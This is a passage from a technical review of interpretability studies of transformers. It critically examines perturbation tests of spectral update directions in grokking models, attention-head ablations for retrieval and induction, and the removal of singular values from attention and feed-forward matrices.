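5. **Intervene on the network.** Change the weights along the direction, or remove the components it points to, and measure both the ability in question and unrelated abilities. A loss of accuracy on everything shows only that the direction matters. To check for circuits that grew together, apply the eigenvector's entries one layer or attention head at a time. If separate parts affect separate abilities, the eigenvector has combined two circuits.

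## Testing update directions by perturbing the model

The most direct way to find out what an eigenvector does is to intervene on the network. In the functional-modes paper, Xu did this with two-layer transformers that had grokked arithmetic modulo 97. Xu moved the trained weights slightly along each leading direction of the recent updates and recorded how the network's internal state changed for every possible input.

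The directions came from the rolling-window Gram matrix of 20 updates to the attention weights. Xu counts the first three as above the spectral edge and calls the weaker ones bulk directions.

### Mapping the response

The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a direction v, which has one entry for each of the 131,072 attention weights, and move the weights along it by 0.5% of their overall length.
2. Run the network on all 9,409 pairs (a, b). For each pair, subtract the old internal state from the new one. The state is the vector of 128 numbers from which the final layer computes the answer.
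3. Square the length of this difference. The result, f(a, b), is large for pairs that are sensitive to the direction.
4. Average f over all pairs that have the same answer, which gives 97 averages, and take the Fourier transform of that list.

Xu then reports the share of the total power (the squared size of the waves) at the strongest frequency. If the averages followed a single wave, the share would be 1. A direction counts as a functional mode if the variation of f across inputs reflects the algebra of the task.

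The attention weights make up only about 45% of the network's parameters. They don't include the input and output matrices, where Nanda and colleagues found the clearest Fourier structure.

### Looking for a head, a pattern or a feature

Xu also looked for more familiar structure in the directions, including whether each one belongs mainly to a single attention head. As defined, the test divides the weights into 32 blocks (two layers, four heads and four matrices per head) and takes the largest block's share of the direction's squared length. This share was about 0.14 for the top three directions in all four operations. Xu compares it with 1/8, the even share for eight heads, and concludes that the directions are spread across all the heads.

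An even split over 32 blocks would give each a share of 1/32, or about 0.03. Under the paper's definition, the largest block has about 4.5 times that, which doesn't rule out localisation. A direction that changed only the query matrices, equally in all eight heads, would have a largest share of 1/8. A single head could hold up to 56% of a direction if each of its four blocks had a share of 0.14. If Xu instead computed the share per head, the definition is wrong but the conclusion holds.

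Xu also tested whether a direction switches a single internal pattern on or off. The changes in the internal state had an effective rank of about 40 out of 128, so they involved many patterns. Xu gives no figure for random directions, so it is unclear whether 40 is high.

One of Xu's results suggests that tools for analysing internal states can detect the structure of these directions, although Xu concludes that they can't. For the leading direction for addition, the first principal component of the changes had 67% of its power at a single frequency, a larger share than any that Xu computed from f after grokking.

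The last test used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild an internal state from a few features in a large dictionary. Xu's autoencoder had 512 features, with 32 active at a time. For each direction, Xu listed the 20 features that changed most, then compared the lists for each pair of top directions. The overlap (the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists) ranged from 0.25 for addition to 0.60 for subtraction. Two random lists would overlap by about 0.02.

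However, 50 random directions in weight space gave average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.83, depending on the operation. Some features evidently respond to almost any change in the weights, so Xu concludes that the overlap is not specific to the leading directions.

Xu also generated random pairs separated by the same angle as the real directions. For every operation, 97% or more of these pairs overlapped at least as much as the real ones. This could mean that the leading directions affect unusually different features, which a test for high overlap would miss.

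### Addition and the strongest of 48 frequencies

For addition, Xu reports these shares from one seed after grokking. The last column is not from the paper and is explained below.

| Direction | Xu's label | Strongest frequency | Share of power | Chance that noise does as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | Edge | 26 | 0.33 | Less than one in a million |
| v₂ | Edge | 26 | 0.16 | 1.3% |
| v₃ | Edge | 25 | 0.40 | Less than one in a million |
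| v₄ | Bulk | 8 | 0.18 | 0.4% |
| v₅ | Bulk | 26 | 0.12 | 12% |

Xu compares the shares with 0.021, the value for a spectrum in which all 48 frequencies have equal power. The highest share, 0.40, is 19 times as large. But Xu always picks the strongest frequency, and its share would exceed 0.021 even for noise, because noise doesn't produce a perfectly flat spectrum.

A fairer baseline, which Xu doesn't calculate, is the average share of the strongest frequency in noise. If the 97 averages were independent Gaussian noise, the powers at the 48 frequencies would be independent draws from an exponential distribution. The largest of 48 such draws is on average 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/48 = 4.46 times their mean, so its share would average 4.46/48, or about 0.093. The highest share is 4.3 times this baseline, compared with 19 times the earlier one. The chance that noise produces a share above x is approximately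 48(1 − x)⁴⁷, which gives the last column of the table.

Two of the three edge directions are still far beyond what noise would produce. The difference between edge and bulk directions is less clear. Xu reports mean shares of 0.29 for the edge and 0.18 for the bulk, a ratio of 1.6, but the edge direction v₂ has a lower share than the bulk direction v₄, and the bulk direction v₅ also peaks at frequency 26.

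The label "edge" is also uncertain. In the theory paper, Xu places the edge at the first position by the end of training for all four operations with this seed. By that measure, only v₁ lies above the edge, and a bulk direction has the highest share. Xu gives a window of 10 updates in that paper instead of 20, which could explain the difference.

The noise calculation also assumes that the network itself has no periodic structure. A network that adds by rotating points on circles does, so almost any change to its attention weights might have a periodic effect on its answers. Perturbing the weights in random directions would measure how strong this effect is. Xu made this comparison for the autoencoder, where it eliminated an apparent excess of more than tenfold, but not for the Fourier test.

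Xu also writes that the same frequencies appear in the trained network, citing Nanda and colleagues for frequency 25 in addition modulo 97. But Nanda and colleagues' main network added modulo 113 and did not use frequency 25. Frequencies can also differ between runs, so the comparison requires the frequencies of the network that Xu perturbed.

Squaring the change complicates this comparison. Suppose the internal state changes by cos(2π·13x/97), where x is the sum a + b. The square is ½ + ½cos(2π·26x/97), so the peak appears at frequency 26 although the network uses 13.

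### Multiplication, subtraction and squares

Multiplication needs a different basis. Every non-zero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, and its exponent is called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their logarithms modulo 96. For example, 5 has logarithm 1 and 25 has logarithm 2, so their product, 125, which equals 28 modulo 97, has logarithm 3.

When Xu listed the averages in the ordinary order of the answers, the top three directions peaked at unrelated frequencies, with shares of at most 0.11. Listing them by discrete logarithm moved all three peaks to frequency 29. The share for v₁ rose from 0.054 to 0.32, and the shares for the three directions rose 2.7-fold on average. As a check, Xu applied the logarithmic order to addition, and the shares fell to 20–30% of their previous values.

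The agreement on frequency 29 is good evidence that the logarithmic order is relevant. The nearly sixfold rise for v₁ is less impressive because it starts from 0.054, well below the 0.093 that noise would average. The answer 0 may explain this low value. It has no logarithm, so it appears only in the ordinary list. If the network handles zero differently, that entry could be an outlier, and a single outlier spreads its power evenly over all frequencies, which would lower the share of the strongest one.

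Apart from that entry, the two lists contain the same averages in a different order. Shuffling the averages many times would therefore give a suitable noise baseline that doesn't assume a Gaussian distribution.

For subtraction, the top three directions peaked at frequencies 16, 6 and 32, and the mean share was about 0.16 for both edge and bulk. Xu reports this as a negative result. It also weakens the claim that the results reflect each task's algebra, because replacing b with −b turns subtraction into addition. The two results might differ simply because each comes from a single run.

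For a² + b², Xu tried five bases, including two based on factorising a² + b² modulo 97. The highest shares were between 0.10 and 0.15, close to those of the bulk directions and not far above the noise average. The identity a² + b² = (a + b)² − 2ab suggests that the network might combine addition and multiplication. Xu then tried to predict the full change in the internal state from waves in a + b, waves in the logarithm of ab, and products of the two (cross-terms), using ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large coefficients.

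The table shows R², the fraction of the variance that the fit explains:

| Operation | Both sets of waves | With cross-terms added |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 0.18–0.31 | 0.29–0.40 |
| ab | 0.12–0.27 | 0.23–0.37 |
| a² + b² | 0.03–0.04 | 0.15–0.16 |

The cross-terms add about 0.1 in every row. Xu describes the last row as a fourfold increase and writes that cross-terms help specifically with a² + b², but the proportional increase is larger there only because the starting value is so small. Adding inputs also automatically improves a regression's score on the data used to fit it. With 9,409 pairs, 1,000 irrelevant terms would raise the R² of an ordinary regression by about 0.1. Xu doesn't give the number of cross-terms or say whether the scores come from held-out pairs.

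The Fourier results partially match a known function for addition and multiplication, each in one seed, and show no clear match for the other two operations. Even in the best case, 60% of the power lies at other frequencies. Averaging by answer also hides any variation between pairs with the same answer.

The match depends on a basis that Xu chose from knowledge of the task. In a language model, nobody knows which functions to look for. Xu calls this case the critical test for the approach.

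### When three tasks share a network

Xu also analysed a network trained on addition, multiplication and a² + b² together, in which the tasks share every layer except the last. In a network trained only on a² + b², the additive spectrum peaked at frequency 17, and frequency 26 had a share of 0.09. In the shared network, the spectrum peaked at frequency 26, whose share rose to 0.20. Because 26 was the main frequency for addition, Xu concludes that the quadratic task reused part of the addition circuit.

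The procedure can't establish that the quadratic task depends on frequency 26. It measures the internal state before the network splits into separate output layers, and that state must carry information about a + b because the addition output needs it. Frequency 26 could therefore appear even if the quadratic output didn't use it. Removing that frequency from the shared state and measuring accuracy on a² + b² would test for the dependence.

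The order of learning is also in doubt. The functional-modes paper lists the grokking steps as 17,900 for addition, 24,800 for multiplication and 30,500 for a² + b². In the multi-task paper, Xu reports the same three numbers but assigns them to multiplication, a² + b² and addition, in that order. If the multi-task paper is right, the quadratic task generalised before addition. It could still have used an unfinished addition circuit, since such circuits can form well before test accuracy rises.

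Xu also argues that the edge directions are not interference weights, partly because they affect the losses of all tasks about equally. They scored 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale where 1 means equal effects, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 for the bulk. But the training loss is the sum of the three task losses, so all three contribute to the gradient along a direction that helps every task. Such a direction tends to rank high in the updates whether or not it forms a single circuit.

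### Sensitivity and need

A response to a perturbation shows that a direction affects the trained network, but not that the network needed to move in that direction to learn. Xu's measure also covers only changes in the internal state, so a direction could score highly even if those changes didn't affect the output.

The connection to learning is even weaker because the published spectra come from checkpoints saved after grokking, when the circuit already existed. If weight decay were the only remaining influence on the attention weights, every update would be a small multiple of the weights themselves, and moving along it would strengthen or weaken the whole existing circuit. The response could then show clear Fourier structure even though these updates had not helped build the circuit.

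To test whether learning needs a direction, a researcher has to block movement along it during training. In the curvature paper, Xu instead limited movement outside 16 leading directions of the weight trajectory, by weakening the part of each gradient outside them from step 500 onwards. Removing 75% of that part delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, or 20 to 25%. Removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs.

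As a control, Xu replaced the leading directions with 16 random ones. Weakening the part outside these random directions changed the grokking time by fewer than 50 steps, except at full strength, when the model again failed to grok. Xu concludes that grokking needs specific learned directions.

The control is less informative than it seems. In a network with 290,000 parameters, sixteen random directions contain almost none of the gradient, so weakening the rest of the gradient is almost the same as multiplying all of it by a constant. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which largely cancels such a constant. The control would therefore cause little delay regardless of what the leading directions do.

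The experiment shows that grokking relies on movement outside the leading directions, but Xu never removed the leading directions themselves. Xu also computed these directions from the whole trajectory, so they aren't the same as the edge directions in the perturbation test.

Xu reports similar results on the Dyck and SCAN tasks, where suppressing the outside part delayed or prevented grokking. Perturbations that increased the commutator defect sped up grokking by about 50% on Dyck and 32% on SCAN. On modular arithmetic, extra pushes along the commutator direction had no effect.

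The multi-task results are harder to interpret. In a network that learned addition and multiplication, Xu removed different fractions of the outside part:

| Fraction removed | Result |
|---|---|
| 1% | 29% later |
| 7% | 203% later |
| 10%, 15% or 25% | No grokking within 50,000 steps |
| 50% | 163% later |

Xu suggests that large networks have several ways to generalise, so a strong disturbance can make them switch to another one. But all these runs used one seed, and the same paper reports that removing 25% with that seed only delayed grokking, from about 13,900 to 23,700 steps. The two experiments have identical formulas, so the apparent threshold at 10% is unreliable until someone explains the discrepancy.

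Xu also describes the test of the loss formula in the theory paper as a causal intervention. But Xu only estimated each direction's effect from the gradient and didn't remove any during training, so the test doesn't show whether the network could learn without a given direction.

### Prominent directions that training can do without

Other researchers have blocked prominent directions during training, but they chose the directions by curvature. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, 2018) found that the gradient soon concentrates in the few directions where the loss curves most sharply. This held across several image networks and suggested that learning might happen mostly in those directions.

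By contrast, *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that keeping only the steep part of each update stopped the training loss from falling, while removing that part left the loss curve essentially unchanged. Networks trained without it from the start often matched or exceeded the usual accuracy, but training frequently became unstable at larger step sizes.

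*BSFA* (2025) reports a consistent result from scaling the two parts separately. Resizing the steep part hardly affected the speed of learning, while resizing the rest had a large effect. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern for a method in which several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them.

This can happen with just two parameters. Gradient descent on the loss ½(100a² + b²), starting at a = 0.1 and b = 1 with a step size of 0.02, flips a between 0.1 and −0.1 at every step while shrinking b by 2%. The movement in a accounts for 99% of the first update's squared length, yet the loss stops falling if the updates keep only that movement. Keeping only the movement in b lowers the loss exactly as before.

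These results don't directly refute Xu's interpretation, because Xu's theory associates the leading update directions with low curvature, and updates that span 100 training steps largely cancel rapid back-and-forth movement. But the experiments show that a direction can dominate the gradient without being necessary for learning.

A dominant direction can also come from the optimiser. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, found one direction that accounted for 60 to 80% of a transformer's long-term movement away from its starting weights. Gradients from individual batches barely aligned with this direction, and it disappeared when Xu replaced AdamW with optimisers from the stochastic gradient descent (SGD) family. If networks trained with those optimisers learn the same abilities, the direction can't be essential for learning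 those abilities.

The missing experiment for the edge directions is to subtract their component from every update, starting before the network groks. Control runs would subtract equally large components along random mixtures of the same recent updates. If removing the edge directions delayed grokking much more than the control removals did, that would be evidence that learning depends on them. The networks are small enough to repeat the experiment with many seeds.

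## Removing components that a spectrum singles out

Removing components from a trained network shows whether the network relies on them. This is simpler than blocking a direction during training, which would show whether the network needs that direction to learn. Researchers rank the components by a spectral score, remove the highest-ranked ones and measure how much performance on a task drops. They compare this with the drop from removing the same number of other components, because almost any damage lowers a network's accuracy somewhat. If removing the highest-ranked components does far more harm, the network needs at least some of them for the task.

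A drop in performance after removing the listed components is weak evidence that the list is complete. If ten components work in a chain, removing any two breaks it, even if the other eight were never identified. Removal can also miss components that have backups. If either of two heads can do a job, removing one has no effect, although both may take part. A test of completeness removes everything except the listed components and checks whether they still perform the task, as Nanda and colleagues did when they kept only five frequencies in the output scores.

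### Four heads that retrieve a code word

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories mixed with a retrieval task. Each text in this task contains a secret code, which is one of 512 words, followed by other material and then a prompt for the code. The model has eight layers with 16 attention heads each.

To score a head, Xu ran 2,000 of these texts through a checkpoint and recorded the head's output, a vector of 32 numbers, at the point where the model must answer. This gives a table with 2,000 rows and 32 columns. The participation ratio is Li and colleagues' effective rank, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), applied to this table, where pᵢ is each squared singular value's share of their sum. (Elsewhere, "participation ratio" usually means 1/Σpᵢ².)

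A head that writes the same vector for every text has a ratio of 1. The ratio should rise when a head starts to retrieve the code, because its output then depends on which word the text contains.

In the run with seed 42, the ratio rose from about 2 to between 22 and 25 in four heads of the first layer. The rise took place between steps 400 and 1,000, and no other head's ratio varied by more than 12. Xu then removed heads from the checkpoint at step 4,000 by setting their outputs to zero:

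| Heads removed | Retrieval accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 1.706 |
| The four chosen heads | 0.151 | 1.823 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 0.847 | 1.802 |
| A random set in the same layer | 0.831 | 1.754 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 0.129 | 3.963 |

Removing the four chosen heads eliminated most of the retrieval ability but hurt ordinary prediction only slightly more than removing the four control heads did. This is good evidence that the chosen heads matter specifically for retrieval. Their attention to the code word was also 42 to 95 times their attention to an average position, compared with at most 18 times for the layer's other heads.

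The heads are partly redundant. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.25, and these four losses add up to 0.37, about half of the 0.69 lost when all four were removed together. Some retrieval also survives without the first layer's heads, since accuracy was still 0.129 and guessing would give 0.002 if the code words are equally common.

### Five more seeds

Xu repeated the experiment with five other seeds. The middle column of results is from step 4,000, except for seed 271, where it is from step 2,000:

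| Seed | Layers of the chosen heads | Accuracy before and after removal | The same at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 | 0.84 → 0.15 | 0.995 → 0.173 |
| 271 | 7 and 8 | 0.53 → 0.27 | Not reported |
| 149 | 7 and 8 | 0.83 → 0.33 | Not reported |
| 256 | 6, 7 and 8 | 0.83 → 0.34 | 0.945 → 0.812 |
| 123 | 6, 7 and 8 | 0.57 → 0.22 | 0.998 → 0.992 |
| 314 | 6 and 8 | 0.68 → 0.37 | 0.889 → 0.862 |

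Removing the chosen heads nearly destroyed the ability in every run at the earlier checkpoints, but by step 10,000 it made little difference in seeds 123 and 314. Xu's statement that removal nearly destroyed the ability across the seeds therefore applies only to the earlier checkpoints.

Other heads had probably learned the same job by then. In the runs that used late layers, Xu found about 10 to 12 heads attending to the code word, but the score had picked out only four to six of them. Removing all 48 heads in the last three layers still cut accuracy at step 10,000 to between 0.13 and 0.29. But those are more than a third of the model's heads, and some of the drop could be general damage, because no control removed the same number of heads elsewhere.

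The cut-off for choosing heads also varied. In seed 42, Xu left out a head whose ratio rose by 12, but the ratios of the heads chosen in seeds 271 and 149 rose by only 9 to 11. Xu gives no rule for setting the cut-off in a new run, and a live monitor would need one.

Removing the heads chosen for one seed sometimes damaged another seed's network. Removing seed 256's chosen heads from seed 149's network lowered accuracy from 0.832 to 0.698. The two lists share two head positions. Removing seed 271's heads, which share no positions with seed 149's, left accuracy at 0.830. Xu concludes that the damage grows with the number of shared heads. But the lists for seeds 149 and 123 also share two positions, and removing seed 123's heads lowered accuracy in seed 149's network by 0.14, while removing seed 149's heads had no effect on seed 123's network.

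The shared positions may not mean much, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. There are five matches across all pairs of the five late-layer seeds, and random choices would produce about 5.1, given how many heads Xu chose in each layer.

The same point affects the claim that seed 42's four first-layer heads belong to a common circuit. Removing the heads with the same numbers from seed 271's network lowered its accuracy from 0.526 to 0.251, slightly more than removing the heads chosen for that network. Xu also found that accuracy fell by 0.16 to 0.34 in three other seeds, though in one of them only at step 10,000, and didn't fall in seed 123. But if the numbering is arbitrary, these are just four random first-layer heads in each network. The control heads for seed 271 came from the last two layers, so they can't show whether removing another four first-layer heads would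 have lowered accuracy as much. Either way, the score missed the first layer's contribution in seed 271's network.

### What the score already assumes

Xu describes the choice of heads as label-free, since the score doesn't use the correct answers. But the score does use texts from the retrieval task and the position where the answer belongs, and it measures the rise over the steps in which the ability appeared, so someone who doesn't know which ability is about to form couldn't compute it. The score is also a statistic of the network's activity, not of its weights.

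For seed 42, Xu tried a version based on parameters. It used Gram matrices over rolling windows of ten updates, restricted to the query, key and value weights of either the four chosen heads or the four control heads. The spectral gap was about 1.6 times as large for the chosen heads, whereas their participation ratio was about seven times as large. With only four heads in each group, a factor of 1.6 might be within the normal variation between heads. Xu had already chosen the heads from their activity, so the test doesn't show that one could have used the updates to find them among all 128.

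The updates gave no earlier warning either. The checkpoints were too far apart to fill a window before step 950, and the participation ratio had mostly finished rising by step 800.

The participation ratio itself probably does not rise before the ability appears. At step 400, accuracy was already above zero while the chosen heads' ratios were still near their minimum. Xu gives the accuracy at step 800, when two of the four ratios peaked, as 0.5 in one place and 0.98 in another. With either value, accuracy and the participation ratio both rose between steps 400 and 800.

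### Induction heads in larger models

Xu also scored heads in language models trained on ordinary text, this time testing induction on sequences of random tokens in which an earlier token reappears. The score was the participation ratio minus one, summed over checkpoints, with each checkpoint weighted by the increase in the logarithm of the number of training tokens. Scoring heads only by the rise in this ratio would have been misleading in the Pythia models, where the ratio for first-layer heads starts at about 60 and then falls sharply.

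| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | The six with the highest scores | 16.1% → 0.85% |
| Pythia, 160 million | Two chosen by attention pattern | 4.7% → 0.05% |
| Pythia, 410 million | The six with the highest scores | 3.7% → 2.1% |
| Pythia, 410 million | Eight chosen by attention pattern | 3.7% → 0.1% |
| Pythia, 410 million | Eleven chosen by attention pattern | 3.7% → 0% |

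In GPT-2, the top six heads included three induction heads. Removing these six lowered accuracy by 15.3 percentage points, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 5.5 points, to 10.6%. Xu calls the first effect about four times larger, but the ratio is 2.8.

The score worked less well in the Pythia models. In both, the six highest-scoring heads mostly attended to the current or the previous token. For the smaller model, Xu used attention patterns to find the two induction heads, so that result doesn't test the score by itself. In the larger model, 11 heads attended to the correct token at least 50 times as strongly as to an average position, but only three of them were among the 30 highest-scoring heads. One of the 11 attended more strongly to the first token of the text than to the correct token, but removing that head alone halved the accuracy on induction.

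Xu set the cut-off at 50 because removing every head above it brought accuracy in this model to 0%, so that result does not independently confirm the list of 11.

Xu accepts that the participation ratio indicates specialised heads in general, and that finding a particular circuit also requires testing attention patterns. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) applied the procedure, with this test included, to four more complex tasks in three models with about a billion active parameters each. The procedure could be reused, but the circuits it identified differed between model families.

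### When removal helps

A single random control can be misleading. In the Pythia model with one billion parameters, accuracy on the induction task was 4.05%, and removing one random set of heads raised it to 36%. When each of eight other random sets was removed instead, accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%. Xu found no consistent explanation. In this model, a chosen set of heads could look important or harmless depending on which random set it was compared with.

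A clear statistical pattern among attention heads can also single out heads whose removal improves the model's predictions. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads that attend to the same inputs, using spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvectors of a matrix of connections. In one of the models, OLMoE, which sends each token through a few of its many feed-forward subnetworks, Xu sorted the inputs by route and found structure among the heads that was three standard deviations stronger than in random partitions of the same inputs. Removing a group of 22 heads found this way lowered the loss by 0.65 nats on the inputs used to find it and by 1.25 nats on the rest. Removing random heads lowered it by 0.08 and 0.20 nats.

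The same paper reports that the participation ratio can also fail this way. At one checkpoint, a group of previous-token heads had high ratios and sharply focused attention, but removing them had no detectable effect on task performance.

The result can also depend on how damage is measured. When Xu removed nine heads from the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, accuracy on ordinary text fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, the raw score of the correct token fell by 3.0, and the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu considers the drop in raw score the clearest sign of damage and suggests that later layers kept it from showing in the loss. But the loss is the average negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, which depends only on the differences between token scores. Since the loss hardly changed, the scores of competing tokens must have fallen by almost as much. The fall in accuracy is therefore better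 evidence that the nine heads matter.

### Finding heads from weights alone

Heads can be chosen without any task inputs. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how well the directions that one component writes to match the directions that a later one reads from. For a write matrix W and a read matrix R, the coupling is

C = ‖RW‖/(‖R‖‖W‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the directions are unrelated, C² averages 1/d, where d is the length of the vector that the model keeps for each token. This generalises the measurement that Elhage and colleagues used to find the induction circuit.

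Wang computed the coupling for every possible pair of components and grouped strongly coupled heads into communities. One community contained all five known induction heads, and removing it eliminated 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. Wang also used the couplings to find that induction depends on two dimensions of the token vectors. Deleting those dimensions removed 82 to 96% of the induction ability in six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

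These results support using weights more strongly than Xu's comparison of update spectra does, though they come from a single preprint. In the Pythia training runs, very strongly coupled pairs appeared within the first thousand steps, so the measure might also help show when circuits form. The two dimensions are a channel that many components can read from and write to, rather than a circuit in themselves, and induction may be only one of the channel's uses.

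### Removing spectral outliers from attention weights

Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, removed singular values instead of heads. They analysed the attention matrices of 11 pretrained transformers and classed every singular value above the Marchenko-Pastur bulk as an outlier. They then set either the outliers or randomly chosen bulk values to zero and tested the models on sentence completion (HellaSwag), exam questions (MMLU) and everyday physical reasoning (PIQA):

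| Model | Singular values removed | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All 112,458 outliers | 0.814 → 0.256 | 0.627 → 0.269 | 0.823 → 0.508 |
| LLaMA-1-7B | 139,423 from the bulk | 0.761 → 0.754 | 0.352 → 0.292 | 0.793 → 0.791 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 186,273 from the bulk | 0.760 → 0.710 | 0.458 → 0.329 | 0.790 → 0.752 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7,013 from the bulk of the value matrices | 0.821 → 0.649 | 0.660 → 0.254 | 0.812 → 0.779 |

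Guessing would score 0.25 on the first two tests and 0.5 on the third, so Mistral-7B lost nearly all the ability these tests measure. But the researchers removed all outliers only from Mistral and bulk values only from the LLaMA models, so no model underwent both removals. They also matched the number of singular values removed but not their size. The outliers account for 87.5% of the sum of squared weights in Mistral's query matrices, and removing that much would probably damage any model.

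The threshold is a more serious problem. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance by dividing the median squared singular value by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter side. For a square matrix, this gives half the median. The upper edge of the bulk is four times the noise variance, so their threshold is twice the median, but the edge in a random square matrix is about six times the median.

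Their rule would therefore classify about 31% of the singular values of a purely random square matrix as outliers, or about 1,290 for a random matrix the size of those in LLaMA-2 (4,096 by 4,096). LLaMA-2's value matrices had 1,392 outliers on average and its query matrices 1,519, so most of these would be expected by chance. Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is approximate but describe the error as slight.

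This also affects their finding that value matrices have far fewer outliers in newer models, where several heads share keys and values. Sharing reduces the value matrix in LLaMA-3-8B to 1,024 by 4,096. By the same rule, a random matrix of that shape would have about 140 outliers, compared with the 219 they counted. Most of the drop from LLaMA-2's 1,392 is therefore due to the matrix's shape.

The Mistral experiment shows that the model depends on roughly the largest third of its singular values, but not that the edge of the bulk separates function from noise. In the last row of the table, removing 7,013 bulk values from LLaMA-3's value matrices reduced its MMLU score to chance, which suggests that the edge doesn't separate them. This result comes from one random draw, so it needs repeating. MMLU also requires the model to answer with a letter, so part of the drop could be a loss of that skill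 rather than of knowledge.

Dewage and colleagues also rank the matrices by importance, with key first, then query, and value far behind. This ranking doesn't come from singular values. They zeroed individual weights more than four standard deviations in size in LLaMA-3-8B:

| Matrix | Weights zeroed | Fall in MMLU (percentage points) | Fall per 100,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 234,239 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
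| Query | 883,337 | 17.2 | 1.9 |
| Value | 98,866 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

The ranking holds for the total fall, but the value matrix ranks above the query matrix when the fall is divided by the number of weights removed. Neither ranking is secure, because the experiment had no control that removed an equal number of other weights from each matrix.

### An important direction or a circuit for one ability

The Mistral and code-word experiments both produced large falls in accuracy, but only the code-word result points to a circuit for a particular ability. In Mistral, accuracy on all three tests fell to about chance, so the removed directions could contain thousands of circuits or basic machinery that every ability uses. In the 51-million-parameter model used for the code-word experiment, retrieval collapsed, while the choice of heads harmed ordinary prediction at most slightly.

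Even that pattern depends on which other abilities the researchers test. A model could lose a rare skill entirely while its average loss on children's stories barely changed. The evidence would be stronger if removing a different set of heads damaged another ability and left retrieval intact.

### Small singular values that matter

Small singular values can also matter to a model's function. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) sorted the singular values of the matrices in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model into ten equal groups by size, then removed one group at a time from all matrices of the same type. Removing the largest tenth did the most harm, but in the two feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth did more harm than removing groups from the middle.

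The bulk has a lower edge as well as an upper one, which helps to explain this. In the earlier 1,024 by 256 layer, the eigenvalues of random weights range from 0.25 to 2.25. Training can push an eigenvalue below 0.25 by making the layer less sensitive to a particular combination of inputs, and the model may come to depend on that weak response. In a square matrix, the random bulk already reaches zero, so no eigenvalue can fall below it.

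The singular vectors outside the bulk at both ends of the spectrum also overlapped strongly with the main directions of variation in the layer's input. In Pythia, the overlap at the large end was present by step 1,000, while the overlap at the small end appeared late in training. A monitor that tracks only the largest eigenvalues could therefore miss some of what a model learns later. The overlap alone is weak evidence that these vectors matter to the network's function, since networks trained on random labels align with their inputs in a similar way. The removal experiments support that conclusion more directly.

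Staats and colleagues also tested a BERT model fine-tuned to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest singular values after fine-tuning severely reduced its accuracy, whereas removing them beforehand made little difference. They conclude that fine-tuning stores much of what it adds in the corresponding singular directions. But a model that loses its small singular values first can repair the damage during fine-tuning, which would produce the same result. Training the other model a little more after the removal would show how much of its lost accuracy is as easy to recover.

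Small image networks, by contrast, keep most of their accuracy without the singular values below the threshold, as compression tests by Nishikawa and colleagues illustrate. The difference may depend on how much the weights changed during training. Staats and colleagues trained one image classifier normally and another in a way that kept its weights close to their random starting values. Removing the smallest 20% of singular values barely affected the first but clearly harmed the second.

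In a further test, they froze the first two layers of a classifier at their random starting values and trained only the later ones. This network reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a fully trained one reached 53.5%. They then removed singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers. The fully trained network still scored about 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance accuracy. Its later layers had learned to use the details of a random transformation, so the network depended on components that training had never changed.

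## Covariances between data and model components

Removing a component shows whether a network needs it for a task, but someone has to choose the task first. An eigenvector of the weights contains no information about which inputs those weights matter for. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore computed covariances between parts of a model and pieces of text. They call the result a susceptibility, after the physical quantity that measures how strongly a material magnetises in a magnetic field.

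### From random changes to a response

For one attention head at one checkpoint, the calculation works as follows:

1. Change the head's weights at random, using the sampler that estimates the LLC, and keep the rest of the network fixed.
2. For each sample, record how far the model's overall loss L has risen above its value at the checkpoint. Call this rise f.
3. For the same samples, record the loss ℓ on one chosen token in its context, minus the overall loss. Call this difference d.
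4. Take the covariance of f and d and reverse its sign.

The susceptibility is therefore

χ = −Cov(f, d), with d = ℓ − L.

Suppose there are two samples, with f equal to 0.1 and 0.3 and d equal to 1.0 and 1.4. The covariance is 0.02, so the susceptibility is −0.02. Changes that do more damage overall also hurt this token more than the average token, which suggests that the head helps predict it. Baker and colleagues call this "expression". If d were 1.4 and 1.0 instead, the susceptibility would be +0.02, which they call "suppression".

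The covariance also predicts how the head responds to a small change in the data. Suppose the chosen token, in its context, replaces a small fraction h of the training data. The overall loss changes from L to L + hd. As in the LLC estimate, the sampler's probability of visiting a setting depends on exp(−nβL), so the change multiplies that probability by exp(−nβhd). With angle brackets for averages over the original samples, the new average of f is

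⟨f exp(−nβhd)⟩ / ⟨exp(−nβhd)⟩.

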